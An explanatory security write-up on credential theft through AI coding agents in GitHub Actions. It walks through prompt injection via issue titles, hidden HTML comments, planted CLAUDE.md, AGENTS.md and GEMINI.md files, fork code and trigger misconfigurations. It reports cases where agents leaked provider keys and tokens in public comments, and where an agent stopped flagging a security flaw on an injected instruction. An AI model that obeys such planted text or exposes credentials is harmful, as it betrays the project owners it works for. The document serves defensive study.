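# Credential theft through AI coding agents in continuous integration jobs that handle untrusted code

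## What does an AI coding agent do in a continuous integration job, and who could attack it?

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds, tests and checks code whenever someone proposes or makes a change to a software project. Many projects now run an AI coding agent in CI. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell or a file reader, and in CI it mostly reviews proposed changes, sorts bug reports and writes small fixes. The machines that do this work often hold credentials, meaning keys and access tokens for cloud accounts, package registries (the public libraries from which programmers download software) and the project itself. On a public project, the agent may also read text and code from strangers. A stranger who takes control of the agent, or gets it to run hostile code, may be able to steal those credentials.

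Most research on the problem concerns GitHub, a code-hosting site, and its CI service, GitHub Actions, but projects on other sites, such as GitLab, can run agents in the same way.

### From a stranger's change to a running agent

Suppose a volunteer wants to fix a bug in a public project. The volunteer lacks permission to change the project's repository, which holds its code and history, so they make a personal copy, called a fork. Anyone with an account can fork any public repository, according to GitHub's *About forks*. The volunteer edits the fork and opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers merge the edit into the original.

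The maintainers keep one or more workflows in the repository. A workflow is a file of automation rules, and it lists the events that trigger it, such as the opening of a pull request. When one of these events occurs, GitHub starts the workflow's jobs. A job is one unit of work, such as running the tests, and its steps run on a single machine, called the runner. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each job unless the project hosts its own runner. Because the steps share the machine, an early step can leave data there for a later one. Some steps are commands that the maintainers wrote, while others call an "action", a reusable component that often comes from another publisher.

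The AI agent is usually packaged as one of these actions. *Codex GitHub Action*, OpenAI's documentation for running its coding agent Codex in CI, includes a sample workflow that starts when someone opens or updates a pull request. The first step copies the repository onto the runner as it would be if the maintainers accepted the change, so the contributor's version of each edited file is on the disk. The next step fetches the original and proposed versions for comparison. The workflow then starts Codex with a review prompt and supplies the provider key, the secret used to call the language model and pay for its use. Codex reads the code and writes a review, which a second job posts as a comment on the pull request.

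As written, this sample would not review our volunteer's change. On public repositories, GitHub withholds secrets from runs that a pull request from a fork triggers this way. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* points this out about the company's own review workflow. Without the secrets, the agent would have no key to call its model. A project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' work has to pick a trigger that releases them.

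Agents also do other work in CI. Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, which announced an action for the company's Gemini CLI agent, describes three uses: labelling and prioritising new issues (the bug reports and requests that users post on a project's page), reviewing pull requests, and carrying out tasks when someone mentions the agent in a comment. Anthropic's Claude Code Action is similar, and on request it can change code and push the changes to the repository.

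These tools are widely used. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Gemini CLI Action. One project can have several of these files, and some are for workflows that no stranger can start, so the figures measure adoption and give only a loose upper limit on exposure to theft through these three products. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, had earlier counted far fewer workflows, with 5,212, 492 and 244 respectively. They collected their sample differently, so the gap is not evidence of growth.

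Many other products use a language model in CI without making it an agent. Of 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined, 160 let a model act, for example by running commands or editing files. Another 572 used a model in a more limited way, typically to return text, and the remaining 301 contained no language model.

### What the agent can reach

A language model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, finds tool requests in that text, carries them out on the runner and adds the results to the model's next input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. For example, a reviewing agent might list the changed files, open a few, search the repository for a function and draft its comment.

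The model's tools depend on the product and the workflow's author. With an ordinary text prompt, Claude has no shell and no access to GitHub's API until the author grants them. OpenAI warns that Codex has broad access on GitHub's own runners unless the author restricts it. Isbarov and colleagues tested workflows that were nearly all unaltered vendor examples, and the tools in these varied just as much. Google's assistant could run five simple commands for reading and printing text. Anthropic's pull request reviewer could view and comment on pull requests. Anthropic's example for sorting issues put no limit on the agent's tools and let any GitHub user trigger the workflow.

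The agent runs inside the job and starts with the job's privileges, so its list of tools matters less than it might seem. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in a GitHub Actions job belongs to one trust domain by default, and secrets sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. An agent that can read files may therefore be able to read credentials unrelated to its task.

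In GitHub's usage, a secret is a credential that the project stores for its workflows. Besides the provider key, a runner may hold cloud credentials and the tokens the project uses to publish its packages. GitHub also issues each job a short-lived credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, and the workflow sets what that token permits, from reading code to changing it. Some jobs can also request an OIDC token, a signed statement of which workflow is running. Outside services grant access in exchange for it, so a project can avoid storing a permanent key.

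Sharing a trust domain within a job made sense when the maintainers had written or chosen every command. GitHub still describes this sharing as a feature for deterministic automation, where it makes components fast and easy to combine. An agent, however, chooses its commands at run time, based partly on what it has just read.

### Why a model may follow a stranger's instructions

The model receives all its input as text: the maintainers' prompt, the pull request description, the file contents and the tool output. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the maintainers meant the agent to treat only as data, and the model follows them. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that this works because all the input ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and the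 model cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is the person who wrote the text that the user asked the model to read.

An attacker can hide the instructions from people. Microsoft threat researchers found an attempted attack in a public repository where the instructions were in an HTML comment inside an issue. Browsers do not display such comments, so a maintainer viewing the page would have seen an ordinary report, while the model receives the raw text, including the comment.

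SQL injection is a comparable flaw in database software, and it has a good remedy. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the input so that the database cannot treat the input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models will get a similar remedy. A model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection.

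Developers try to supply the missing separation by labelling each stretch of text with a role, such as user or tool, and training the model to give text from a tool no authority. But models misjudge roles, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) presents evidence that this confusion predicts whether an injection succeeds. The paper also cites earlier tests in which human attackers, and automated attacks that adapted to their target, had success rates close to 100 per cent against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

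Isbarov and colleagues found that the leading models are increasingly resistant to instructions in a pull request's description. But a model's tendency to refuse may change with the wording or location of the instruction, and the attacker chooses both.

### The attacker

The attacker in this research has only the ordinary access that open-source projects give the public so that people can contribute. Isbarov and colleagues assume someone with a GitHub account who can open pull requests from a fork, add files to them and post issues and comments. This person cannot push code to the project's main branch, has no administrator rights and cannot read the secrets. Wang and colleagues set nearly the same limits and add that the attacker cannot edit workflow files or repository settings. Both groups also assume that GitHub, the runners and the model's provider are uncompromised.

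An attacker can read the workflow files in a public repository. Microsoft notes that these files show how the project has configured its agent, including the routes by which data could get out. An attacker can also test malicious instructions on a copy of the repository before using them on the original. Microsoft found such instructions in a fork of a large documentation project and believes that whoever wrote them was using the fork to find out what worked.

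Because of several safeguards, not all of those 30,300 workflows are open to the public. By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action refuse to run for a user who lacks write access to the repository. GitHub can also hold a run from a fork until a maintainer approves it, as GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* describes. Isbarov and colleagues leave this approval requirement out of their tests, reasoning that an agent that never starts cannot leak anything and that approval restores the full exposure.

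Maintainers have ordinary reasons to switch the safeguards off. An agent that labels incoming issues is of little use if it ignores issues from the public, and Wang and colleagues' main example is a workflow from OpenAI's own Codex repository that let any user trigger the agent for this purpose. Even when the write-access check is on, it applies only to the person who triggers the run. If a maintainer asks the agent to look into a stranger's issue, the maintainer passes the check and the stranger's text still reaches the model.

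### What a theft requires

Controlling the agent does not by itself let an attacker steal data. In June 2025, Willison described the dangerous combination as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out.

Isbarov and colleagues apply the idea to CI, where the combination arises almost by default. The pull request or issue is the untrusted content, and the private data includes the credentials on the runner. For communication, a job has many possible exit channels, meaning routes by which a stolen credential can leave. These include a web request to the attacker's server, a public comment, and a log that anyone can read. Even an agent that can only comment on pull requests can publish what it finds.

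A workflow can still combine all three capabilities when its work is split between jobs. In OpenAI's sample workflow, the agent runs in one job and a second job posts whatever text the agent produced as a comment, including any credential in it. Microsoft advises, under the name "Agents Rule of Two", never giving one workflow all three capabilities.

An attack can fail even when everything it needs is in place. Isbarov and colleagues extracted a live GITHUB_TOKEN from a working job, but only after restrictions on the network and the sandbox (a confined environment for the agent's commands) had blocked simpler attempts.

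An attacker can exploit the combination by persuading the model or by running code, and the difference matters for defence. In a persuasion attack, the attacker writes text that the model accepts as an instruction, and the agent then uses its own legitimate tools to collect the credential. The attack fails if the model recognises the trick and refuses. The job need not run any of the attacker's code, which weakens an older rule of CI security, that a privileged job is safe as long as it never runs what a stranger has submitted. As Isbarov and colleagues observe, the agent is the privileged party here, and natural language steers it.

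An attacker can get hostile code to run without manipulating the model. If the agent's task is to check that a pull request passes the project's tests, the pull request can alter those tests, and an altered test can read whatever the agent's process can read unless something on the runner confines it. Training the agent to refuse suspicious instructions doesn't prevent this, because the maintainers themselves asked it to run the tests. An attacker can also write a pull request description that manipulates the agent into running a script from the same pull request. Once the script is running, a later refusal by the model may come too late.

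## When does a stranger's pull request or issue reach an agent that holds secrets?

Two checks can stop a stranger's pull request or issue from reaching an agent that holds secrets. First, GitHub decides whether a workflow's jobs may have secrets, based on the event that started the workflow. Then the action that runs the agent usually checks who caused the event and refuses anyone without write access to the repository. Maintainers can relax either check, and they have a reason to when the agent is meant to serve the public.

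### What GitHub gives each kind of run

The trigger limits the secrets and token permissions a job can hold. The table shows that limit for five triggers that a person without write access can set off on a public repository. It follows GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, but for issues and issue comments that page gives only the branch whose code the run uses. The secrets and token permissions for those two triggers come from *Triggers and Privilege*, a guide to workflow security.

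| Trigger | What sets it off | Code that the standard checkout step fetches | Secrets | GITHUB_TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | A stranger opens or updates a pull request | The stranger's changes, merged into the project's code | None | Read-only |
| `pull_request_target` | A stranger opens or updates a pull request | The project's default branch | Available | Up to read and write |
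| `issues` | A stranger opens or edits an issue | The project's default branch | Available | Up to read and write |
| `issue_comment` | A stranger comments on an issue or pull request | The project's default branch | Available | Up to read and write |
| `workflow_run` | Another workflow starts or finishes, including one that a fork pull request started | The project's default branch | Available, even if the earlier workflow had none | Up to read and write |

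A job receives only the secrets that its workflow file names, and the file can also limit what the token permits. Cline, a coding agent, had a workflow that used Claude to sort incoming issues. According to *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, the workflow restricted the token and directly exposed only one secret, the Anthropic provider key. It still put the title of a stranger's issue straight into Claude's prompt.

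Of the five triggers, only `pull_request` puts the stranger's code on the runner by default, and only `pull_request` withholds secrets. There is a good reason for the pairing. Under this trigger the workflow file itself comes from the proposed change, so a stranger can rewrite it. If GitHub supplied secrets to these runs, anyone could open a pull request that prints them, as RunsOn's *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions* explains. (RunsOn is a company that sells runners.)

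`pull_request_target` is meant for tasks that need a token with write access, such as labelling a stranger's pull request or commenting on it. The workflow file and the code both come from the default branch, the project's main line of development. Strangers cannot change that branch, so GitHub gives the run access to secrets. GitHub also starts the run immediately, without the maintainer approval that a first-time contributor's `pull_request` run normally needs.

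When a maintainer calls an agent by commenting on a pull request from a fork, the location of the comment can determine whether the agent gets secrets. A comment in the general conversation triggers `issue_comment`, and the job can have secrets. A comment on a particular line of the proposed code triggers `pull_request_review_comment`. GitHub applies the same fork restrictions to that event as to `pull_request`, so the agent would lack those secrets.

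The restrictions on `pull_request` apply only to forks. A pull request from a branch of the project's own repository runs with the usual secrets, because only someone with write access could have put the change there. Administrators of private repositories can choose to send secrets to runs from forks too.

### The pwn request

Before anyone put an agent in CI, attackers were already exploiting triggers that start privileged workflows, which have secrets or a token that can write. In the best-known method, the "pwn request", someone with no access to a repository opens a pull request that starts such a workflow and gets it to run their code.

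The exposure usually begins when a maintainer wants tests to work for outside contributors. Suppose the tests need a password for a private package registry. Under `pull_request` they fail for every outside contributor, so the maintainer switches the workflow to `pull_request_target`. The password is now available, but the checkout step fetches the default branch, so the tests don't check the contributor's changes. The maintainer then adds a line to make the step fetch the contributor's version. The next step installs the project's dependencies and runs the tests, and both of these execute files that the contributor controls. An attacker only has to put hostile code in one of those files for it to run on a machine that holds the password and perhaps a token that can change the repository.

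RunsOn notes that fetching the code is harmless until a later step runs it, but GitHub has concentrated on the fetching because it can intervene there. GitHub (2026) made version 7 of its standard checkout action refuse a fork's code under `pull_request_target`, unless the workflow's author sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. The refusal also covers `workflow_run` when a pull request started the earlier workflow. In July 2026, GitHub extended the refusal to the three previous major versions.

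The checkout action's new check does not stop workflows that fetch the fork's code with a direct Git command, or workflows that start on `issue_comment`, which projects commonly use to test a pull request when somebody types a command in a comment. Projects that have pinned the action to an older version for safety do not receive the check.

GitHub closed a less direct route in June 2026. Workflows can save files in a cache to make later runs faster, and until then a privileged run on a stranger's pull request could write to the default branch's cache. An attacker who controlled such a run could leave hostile files there for a trusted workflow to restore later. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), runs that a person without write permission can start now get only read access to that cache by default.

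These safeguards protect against running a stranger's code. Under the usual advice, a privileged job may still fetch the code as long as it treats the files as data. That rule is workable for a script that counts changed lines, but much harder to keep with an agent, because an agent reads the files to decide what to do next.

### Why an agent pulls projects towards privileged triggers

Many projects can build and test a stranger's code without secrets, so `pull_request` is enough for them. But an agent that calls a commercial model always needs a provider key, which a `pull_request` run from a fork does not receive. A maintainer's approval allows the run to start but does not supply the key. Even with the key, the job could not post the agent's review, because its token is read-only.

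The maintainer therefore has to give something up. They can leave outside contributions without automatic review, have a person start the agent with a comment each time, or inspect each change and push it to a branch of their own repository, where secrets are available. Isbarov and colleagues call `pull_request_target` the natural configuration for reviewing every contribution without human involvement, though this is their judgement and not a count of what projects have done.

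For their experiments, they changed the trigger in Google's example workflow for Gemini CLI from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, because fork pull requests could not otherwise reach the stored key. Google documents this option with a security warning. Their finding that an attacker can steal the Gemini key therefore applies to projects that have made this change, not to Google's example as published.

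Changing the trigger to `pull_request_target` may not be enough to make that theft possible, either. The successful attack relied on the agent loading the project's standing instructions from a GEMINI.md file in the attacker's pull request. Under `pull_request_target`, the standard checkout step fetches the project's own copy of that file unless the workflow requests the contributor's version. The researchers' inventory of workflows records a checkout of the proposed change for Codex, but not for Gemini. By GitHub's documented rules, a project that changed only the trigger would not put the stranger's GEMINI.md on the runner, although the agent could still read the pull request's text.

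Their Claude and Codex runs are harder to interpret because the paper does not state whether the pull requests came from forks, or which account opened them. Both runs used the vendors' examples unmodified and started on `pull_request`, and in both the agent clearly reached its model. For each run, the researchers created a new public repository and stored the keys it needed as secrets. A pull request from a fork could not have used those keys, because of the same rule that led the researchers to alter the Gemini workflow.

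Other details suggest that the attacker's account had write access. The attack on Codex ended with a live GITHUB_TOKEN in a comment on the pull request, and a job with a fork's read-only token could not have posted that comment. Both vendors' actions also reject callers without write access by default, and the inventory lists an exemption only for Claude's issue-sorting workflow. But the paper's attacker works from an external fork, and according to the paper, the nine pull request attacks in its test of defences came from outside the list of trusted authors. An account with write access could be missing from that list, which would reconcile most of these details, but this is only a guess.

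If the accounts did have write access, the Claude and Codex results show what an agent does once it receives hostile content, but not that a stranger could have got the content to it under the default settings. For a fork pull request on a public repository, GitHub's rules keep the agent from running unless its key comes from somewhere other than the repository's secrets. The paper argues that an agent weakens the protection of `pull_request` even without a change of trigger, because the stranger's text can steer it, but this applies only if the agent runs.

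GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set that date for blocking the privileged trigger by default in all public repositories, a month later than first planned. It also scheduled two two-hour trial blocks in November, during which affected runs would fail, so that maintainers could find the workflows that depended on the trigger. Under the new default, a public project can use the trigger only if an explicit policy allows it, and that policy may name individual workflow files. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

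The block should catch projects that adopted `pull_request_target` without understanding it. A maintainer who needs the trigger to give an agent its key can still allow it, but this brings back the original risk. The announcement covers only this trigger. An agent that starts on a new issue, a comment or the end of another workflow can still have its secrets, so some projects may move their agents to one of those triggers.

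### The agent's own check on who may start it

GitHub's rules don't prevent a stranger's issue or comment from reaching an agent that holds secrets. Often the only automatic obstacle is the caller check, by which Claude Code Action and Codex Action refuse by default to run for someone without write access. A stranger's issue still starts the workflow, but the action stops before it calls the model.

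Claude Code Action has a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, that admits people who would fail this check. Anthropic's published example for sorting issues uses it to admit everyone, so a maintainer who copies the example will admit everyone too. Codex Action can also admit everyone, as it did in OpenAI's own issue-labelling workflow.

Some workflows have no check on who can start the agent. In the example Cline workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested, anyone could start the agent by writing its name in a comment, and the agent could then use its tools without restriction. Maintainers can add a check themselves. GitHub labels each comment's author with their relationship to the repository, such as owner or member, and the workflow can require one of those labels before it starts the agent. Strangers can still open issues, but someone on the project has to decide which ones the agent reads.

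Such a check can also accept the wrong caller. The security researcher RyotaK passed one with a self-registered app. The check also doesn't verify who wrote the text the agent will read.

In February 2026 the security researcher Stawinski reported an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker waits for a reviewer to start the agent on a pull request, then replaces the pull request's title. The caller check passes because the reviewer is allowed to start the agent, but the agent can read a title that the reviewer never saw.

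adnanthekhan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an earlier attack on GitHub's own Copilot agent, which wrote code and opened a pull request when a maintainer assigned it an issue. An attacker could file an ordinary feature request and wait for the assignment. In the few seconds before Copilot read the issue, the attacker could edit it to add instructions, then restore the original wording and delete the edited version from the history. Careful review by the maintainer, even of the raw text, would not have caught the instructions because they were added only after the issue was assigned.

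The added instructions told Copilot to create a workflow that ran on `pull_request_target` and passed the repository's secrets to a component the attacker controlled. GitHub required a maintainer to approve workflow runs that Copilot triggered, but not runs that other people triggered, so the attacker could start the workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. Within days of the report in May 2025, GitHub stopped such pull requests from triggering the workflow, and in July it fixed the race over the issue's text. Since December 2025, `pull_request_target` has used only workflow files from the default branch, so an attacker can't use it to start a workflow that exists only on another branch.

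The Copilot case, which GitHub has fixed, involved a coding service rather than an agent inside an existing CI job. But the same problem can occur wherever a person approves text that its author can still edit before the agent fetches it. A maintainer who follows security advice and reads an issue before starting the agent may therefore approve a different version from the one the agent reads.

### A test-log attack that worked only for the owner

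`workflow_run` was meant to provide a safe way to combine strangers' code with secrets. When GitHub (2020) introduced it, the company suggested splitting the work between two workflows. The first runs on the pull request without privileges and saves its results, and the stranger's code runs only there. The second then starts from the default branch, with secrets and a write token, and analyses the results or posts them as a comment.

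However, the stranger does influence the results, and an agent in the privileged half may read them. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with an example workflow that starts Claude when a project's tests fail and asks it to repair the code. The workflow downloads the log of the failed tests and puts it in Claude's prompt. The researchers were using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest possible attacks, and it proposed adding a test whose error message contained instructions disguised as steps to perform after the repair. The instructions would pass from the pull request into the log, and then to the privileged agent.

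This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. Claude repaired the code and then moved the label of a published release to a new version that nobody had reviewed. Anyone who downloaded the release by its label would have received the altered code. The aim was to tamper with a release rather than steal a credential, but the route would have delivered a stranger's text to an agent with both secrets and write permission.

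The researchers then repeated the attack from an outside account with a fork, and the agent never started. The workflow ran the agent only if GitHub's event data included the pull request behind the failed tests. GitHub leaves that field empty for pull requests from forks, as RunsOn also documents, so it skipped the job. The attack therefore required permission to push a branch to the repository. The study's threat model excluded attackers with that permission, so the researchers dropped the attack from their results.

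This case shows that tests can mislead when they use the owner's account or simulate GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues note that a simulator would have reported a serious vulnerability here, because its developers would have had no reason to reproduce the empty field. Changing the account reversed the result, which is why the missing details about the Claude and Codex pull requests matter.

The project was safe partly by luck, though. The condition appears to have been a way of finding the right pull request, and it kept strangers out only because GitHub leaves one field empty for pull requests from forks. Other workflows have to work around that empty field to serve forks. In RunsOn's sample for reporting test coverage, the unprivileged workflow saves the pull request's number in a file, which the privileged one then reads. The sample contains no agent and accepts only digits from the file.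 If a maintainer used the same workaround to give an agent the logs of strangers' failed tests, the job would start for forks, without the condition that blocked this attack.

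## How do a stranger's words, files or code take control of the agent?

An attacker whose contribution reaches a privileged agent still has to make the job do something useful to them. They can write instructions in an issue or pull request and hope the model follows them. They can also supply a file that the agent loads as the project's own rules, or code that the job runs. If a later script acts on the agent's answer, influencing that answer may be enough. These routes depend to different degrees on how the model responds, and attackers often combine them.

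### Titles, descriptions and comments

When a stranger opens an issue, GitHub passes its title and body to the workflow as part of the event. Many workflows contain a prompt template that GitHub fills in with these fields, so the model receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's words as one message.

*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for the security company Aikido, describes an early documented case in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where a workflow used an agent to sort new issues. The workflow first copied each issue's title and body into environment variables, a standard precaution against script injection, in which a shell executes a stranger's text as a command. The model still received that text. The agent had access to the Gemini provider key, a Google Cloud token and a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access, and it could view, edit and comment on issues.

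Aikido's researchers wrote an issue that began as a complaint about a broken login button. Below the complaint, they added text formatted as an extension of the project's standing instructions in GEMINI.md. In it, they instructed Gemini to finish its normal work and then replace the issue's text with the provider key and the GITHUB_TOKEN. Gemini did so using only the tools the maintainers had granted it, since editing issues was part of its job. The researchers worked on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed its workflow within four days of their report.

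This kind of attack can work even if the workflow keeps the stranger's text out of the prompt. Aikido also tested Claude Code Action with its caller check switched off. According to Daelman, an attacker could then almost always get a privileged token, even when Claude fetched the text itself with its tools.

By April 2026, Google's issue-sorting agents were again open to attack. Lisichkin (2026) reported in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that researchers at Pillar Security had found a vulnerable workflow in the Gemini CLI repository and at least eight other Google repositories. In one of these, Draco, they opened an issue that got Gemini to publish its provider key and OIDC credentials in the issue's text. They blanked the text immediately and told Google.

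A fault in Gemini CLI let such agents run shell commands that their settings did not allow. Workflow authors could list the permitted commands, but these workflows used a mode that approves every tool call automatically, and in that mode Gemini CLI ignored the list. An agent permitted only to print text could therefore run any shell command. Google confirmed the fault in a security advisory of 24 April 2026, listed in the public vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Gemini CLI has enforced the list in this mode since version 0.39.1.

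Anthropic's harness also failed to detect that a permitted command could run other programs. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes work that Elad Meged of Novee Security presented at the Black Hat conference that August. Claude Code ran 23 security checks on shell commands. The checks treated the value of one Git option as harmless text, but Git used it as the path of a program to run. An attacker whose text had steered Claude could therefore run any code through a seemingly safe command. Anthropic has since patched this flaw.

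The wording of an instruction can affect whether the model follows it. According to Lisichkin, the model refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, yet it ran Pillar's instruction, which never mentioned secrets. A request to print a process's settings looks like routine debugging, but its output may include every key the process holds.

Isbarov and colleagues similarly got Cline to post a public list of its owner's private repositories by writing an issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request. Their more explicit issue, which posed as a credential audit and asked the agent to post its token, failed against Claude and Gemini. The Cline test used an older and smaller model, GPT-4o mini, so the wording may not fully explain the different results.

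### Comment and Control

Also in April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that event text could make agents from three vendors leak credentials. He called the attack "Comment and Control" in a post that ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. The name plays on "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct compromised machines. In Guan's attacks, GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials, so the attacker needed no server.

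Guan's first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The action inserted the pull request's title directly into its prompt. It also ran Claude without restricting its tools and gave it all of the job's environment variables. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end the surrounding prompt and then asked Claude to list the running processes and their settings. Claude ran the commands and reported the output as a security finding, which the action posted as a comment on the pull request. The comment contained the Anthropic provider key and the GITHUB_TOKEN.

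Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested Google's action for Gemini CLI. The attacker opened an issue with instructions in its title, then added increasingly forceful instructions in comments. The action put the title, body and comments into the agent's prompt. Gemini replied by posting its full provider key in a public comment.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent required a maintainer's help. The attacker filed an issue with a harmless debugging request and hid further instructions in an HTML comment. A maintainer who saw only the visible request could assign the issue to Copilot. Copilot read the hidden text, collected the settings of the running processes, encoded them and committed them to a pull request in a file that held four credentials. GitHub had tried to prevent such thefts by removing credentials from the agent's shell, scanning its commits for secrets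 and restricting its network access, but the attack got past all three measures.

In the PromptPwnd case, the vulnerable prompt was in one project's workflow file. Anthropic's security reviewer built its prompt inside the product, so a project could be vulnerable even if its maintainers had never written a prompt. However, Guan acknowledges that because the attack on the reviewer starts from a pull request, a stranger can use it to steal stored secrets only if the repository makes them available to runs triggered that way.

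The vendors' first fixes left this route of attack open. Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used to list processes, but he pointed out that another common command could read the same data. Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt but did not change the agent's tools, according to an update in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of Copilot's architecture.

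All these attacks still depend on the model following text from an issue or pull request, which newer models often don't do. Aikido's researchers tried to get around this by making part of their issue look like an addition to GEMINI.md. An attacker who can supply the actual file can put the instructions there directly.

### Configuration files in a pull request

Coding agents look for a file of project instructions when they start. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, Codex uses AGENTS.md and Gemini CLI uses GEMINI.md. Maintainers write these files to explain, for example, how to build the project or which coding style to follow.

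In configuration-file injection, an outsider adds or edits one of these files in a fork and opens a pull request. If the workflow checks out the proposed change, the outsider's version of the file is on the runner when the agent starts. Isbarov and colleagues describe how each product loads it. Gemini CLI adds GEMINI.md to what it treats as trusted project memory, and Codex searches the folders for AGENTS.md. Claude Code Action has a built-in instruction that Claude should "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Each agent loads the file before it begins its review, so the outsider sets the rules for reviewing a pull request that nobody has accepted yet.

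CLAUDE.md has more authority than the pull request's description because the harness presents it as guidance from the operator, meaning whoever set up the agent. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text that arrives during the task. The description arrives during the task, so the model has some reason to treat it as material to review. With CLAUDE.md presented as the operator's guidance, the model can't distinguish a file the owner wrote from one a stranger wrote.

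Training the model to better resist instructions in pull request descriptions therefore does not block this route. A vendor also cannot simply tell the model to distrust the file, because the file exists to give the agent a project's genuine rules. The researchers note that the feature would not work without that trust.

They tested the effect of this authority by putting the same instruction, which asked Gemini to recover its provider key from a running process and publish it, in two places. It failed in every run on all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md. The wording was the same, so the difference came from the file's position in the agent's instructions. Placement mattered less with some other models. GPT-4o mini complied with both test instructions from either place, while the newest Claude and GPT models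 in the study resisted both even in a configuration file.

Results from other platforms fit this explanation. On GitLab, two attacks on Claude worked when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the pull request's description, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, the token theft worked equally well from either place. The researchers suggest that the Hugging Face agent may not separate the operator's instructions from the text of the pull request, but they did not examine the agent to check.

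A malicious configuration file need not contain any suspicious instructions. In another of the researchers' tests, the pull request included a security check that compared tokens in a way that could leak information through its timing, a known weakness. According to the accompanying CLAUDE.md, a separate team reviewed such comparisons and the reviewer should not flag them. Claude followed this rule and described the comparison as properly handled. When the researchers removed the file, Claude reported the weakness. The attack did not steal a credential, but such a file is hard to recognise as hostile because large organisations do divide reviews between teams, and a genuine project could have the same rule.

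Security researchers had already attacked desktop coding assistants through their instruction files. In those attacks, a developer is usually present and the project has adopted the malicious file, perhaps from a public collection of templates. In CI, the agent runs unattended, and the file can take effect before anyone decides to adopt it.

An attacker may be able to plant an instruction file without opening a pull request. Witts describes an attack by Meged on Codex in which the agent ran twice in the same folder. In the first pass, the attacker got malicious instructions written to AGENTS.md. The second pass had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted, which gave the attacker's text an operator's authority. SC Media identifies the target as OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues. OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs and documenting AGENTS.md as an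 untrusted input, according to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026). Other projects that run an agent in several passes over a shared folder may have the same problem.

The list of files to guard also keeps growing, because vendors decide which files their agents load. During their study, Isbarov and colleagues saw it expand from Markdown files to include TOML files for Gemini commands and Python and TypeScript files for custom Claude tools. They did not test attacks through these newer files, but a custom tool would give an attacker a more direct opportunity because it is a program as well as a source of instructions.

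### Code from the fork

An agent that tests a change from a fork may also run the fork's build scripts and install hooks, which are scripts that a package manager may run when it installs a package. An outsider can edit both in the fork. These scripts normally inherit the environment of the process that launched them, and they can read any credential that the harness has not removed or isolated.

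As with altered tests, a theft can succeed even if the model would refuse to steal credentials. An attacker can also hide the hostile code where the model is unlikely to read it, such as deep in a build script or in a compiled file.

Sometimes the harness acts on the contributor's files as it starts, so the attack doesn't even require a decision to run something. This was the flaw in Gemini CLI identified as CVE-2026-12537 (CVE numbers are the standard public identifiers for software flaws). The primary source is Google's April 2026 advisory, which also described the ignored command lists, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links the CVE number to the advisory's identifier.

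Gemini CLI can load environment variables from a file in a project's `.gemini` folder. In interactive use, it processes such files only after the user chooses to trust the folder. In CI, there is no user to ask, and earlier versions trusted the folder automatically, according to OSV's copy of the advisory. That was reasonable when the folder contained only the maintainers' work, but in a workflow that reviewed pull requests, it could contain a stranger's files, and the variables in those files could lead to code execution.

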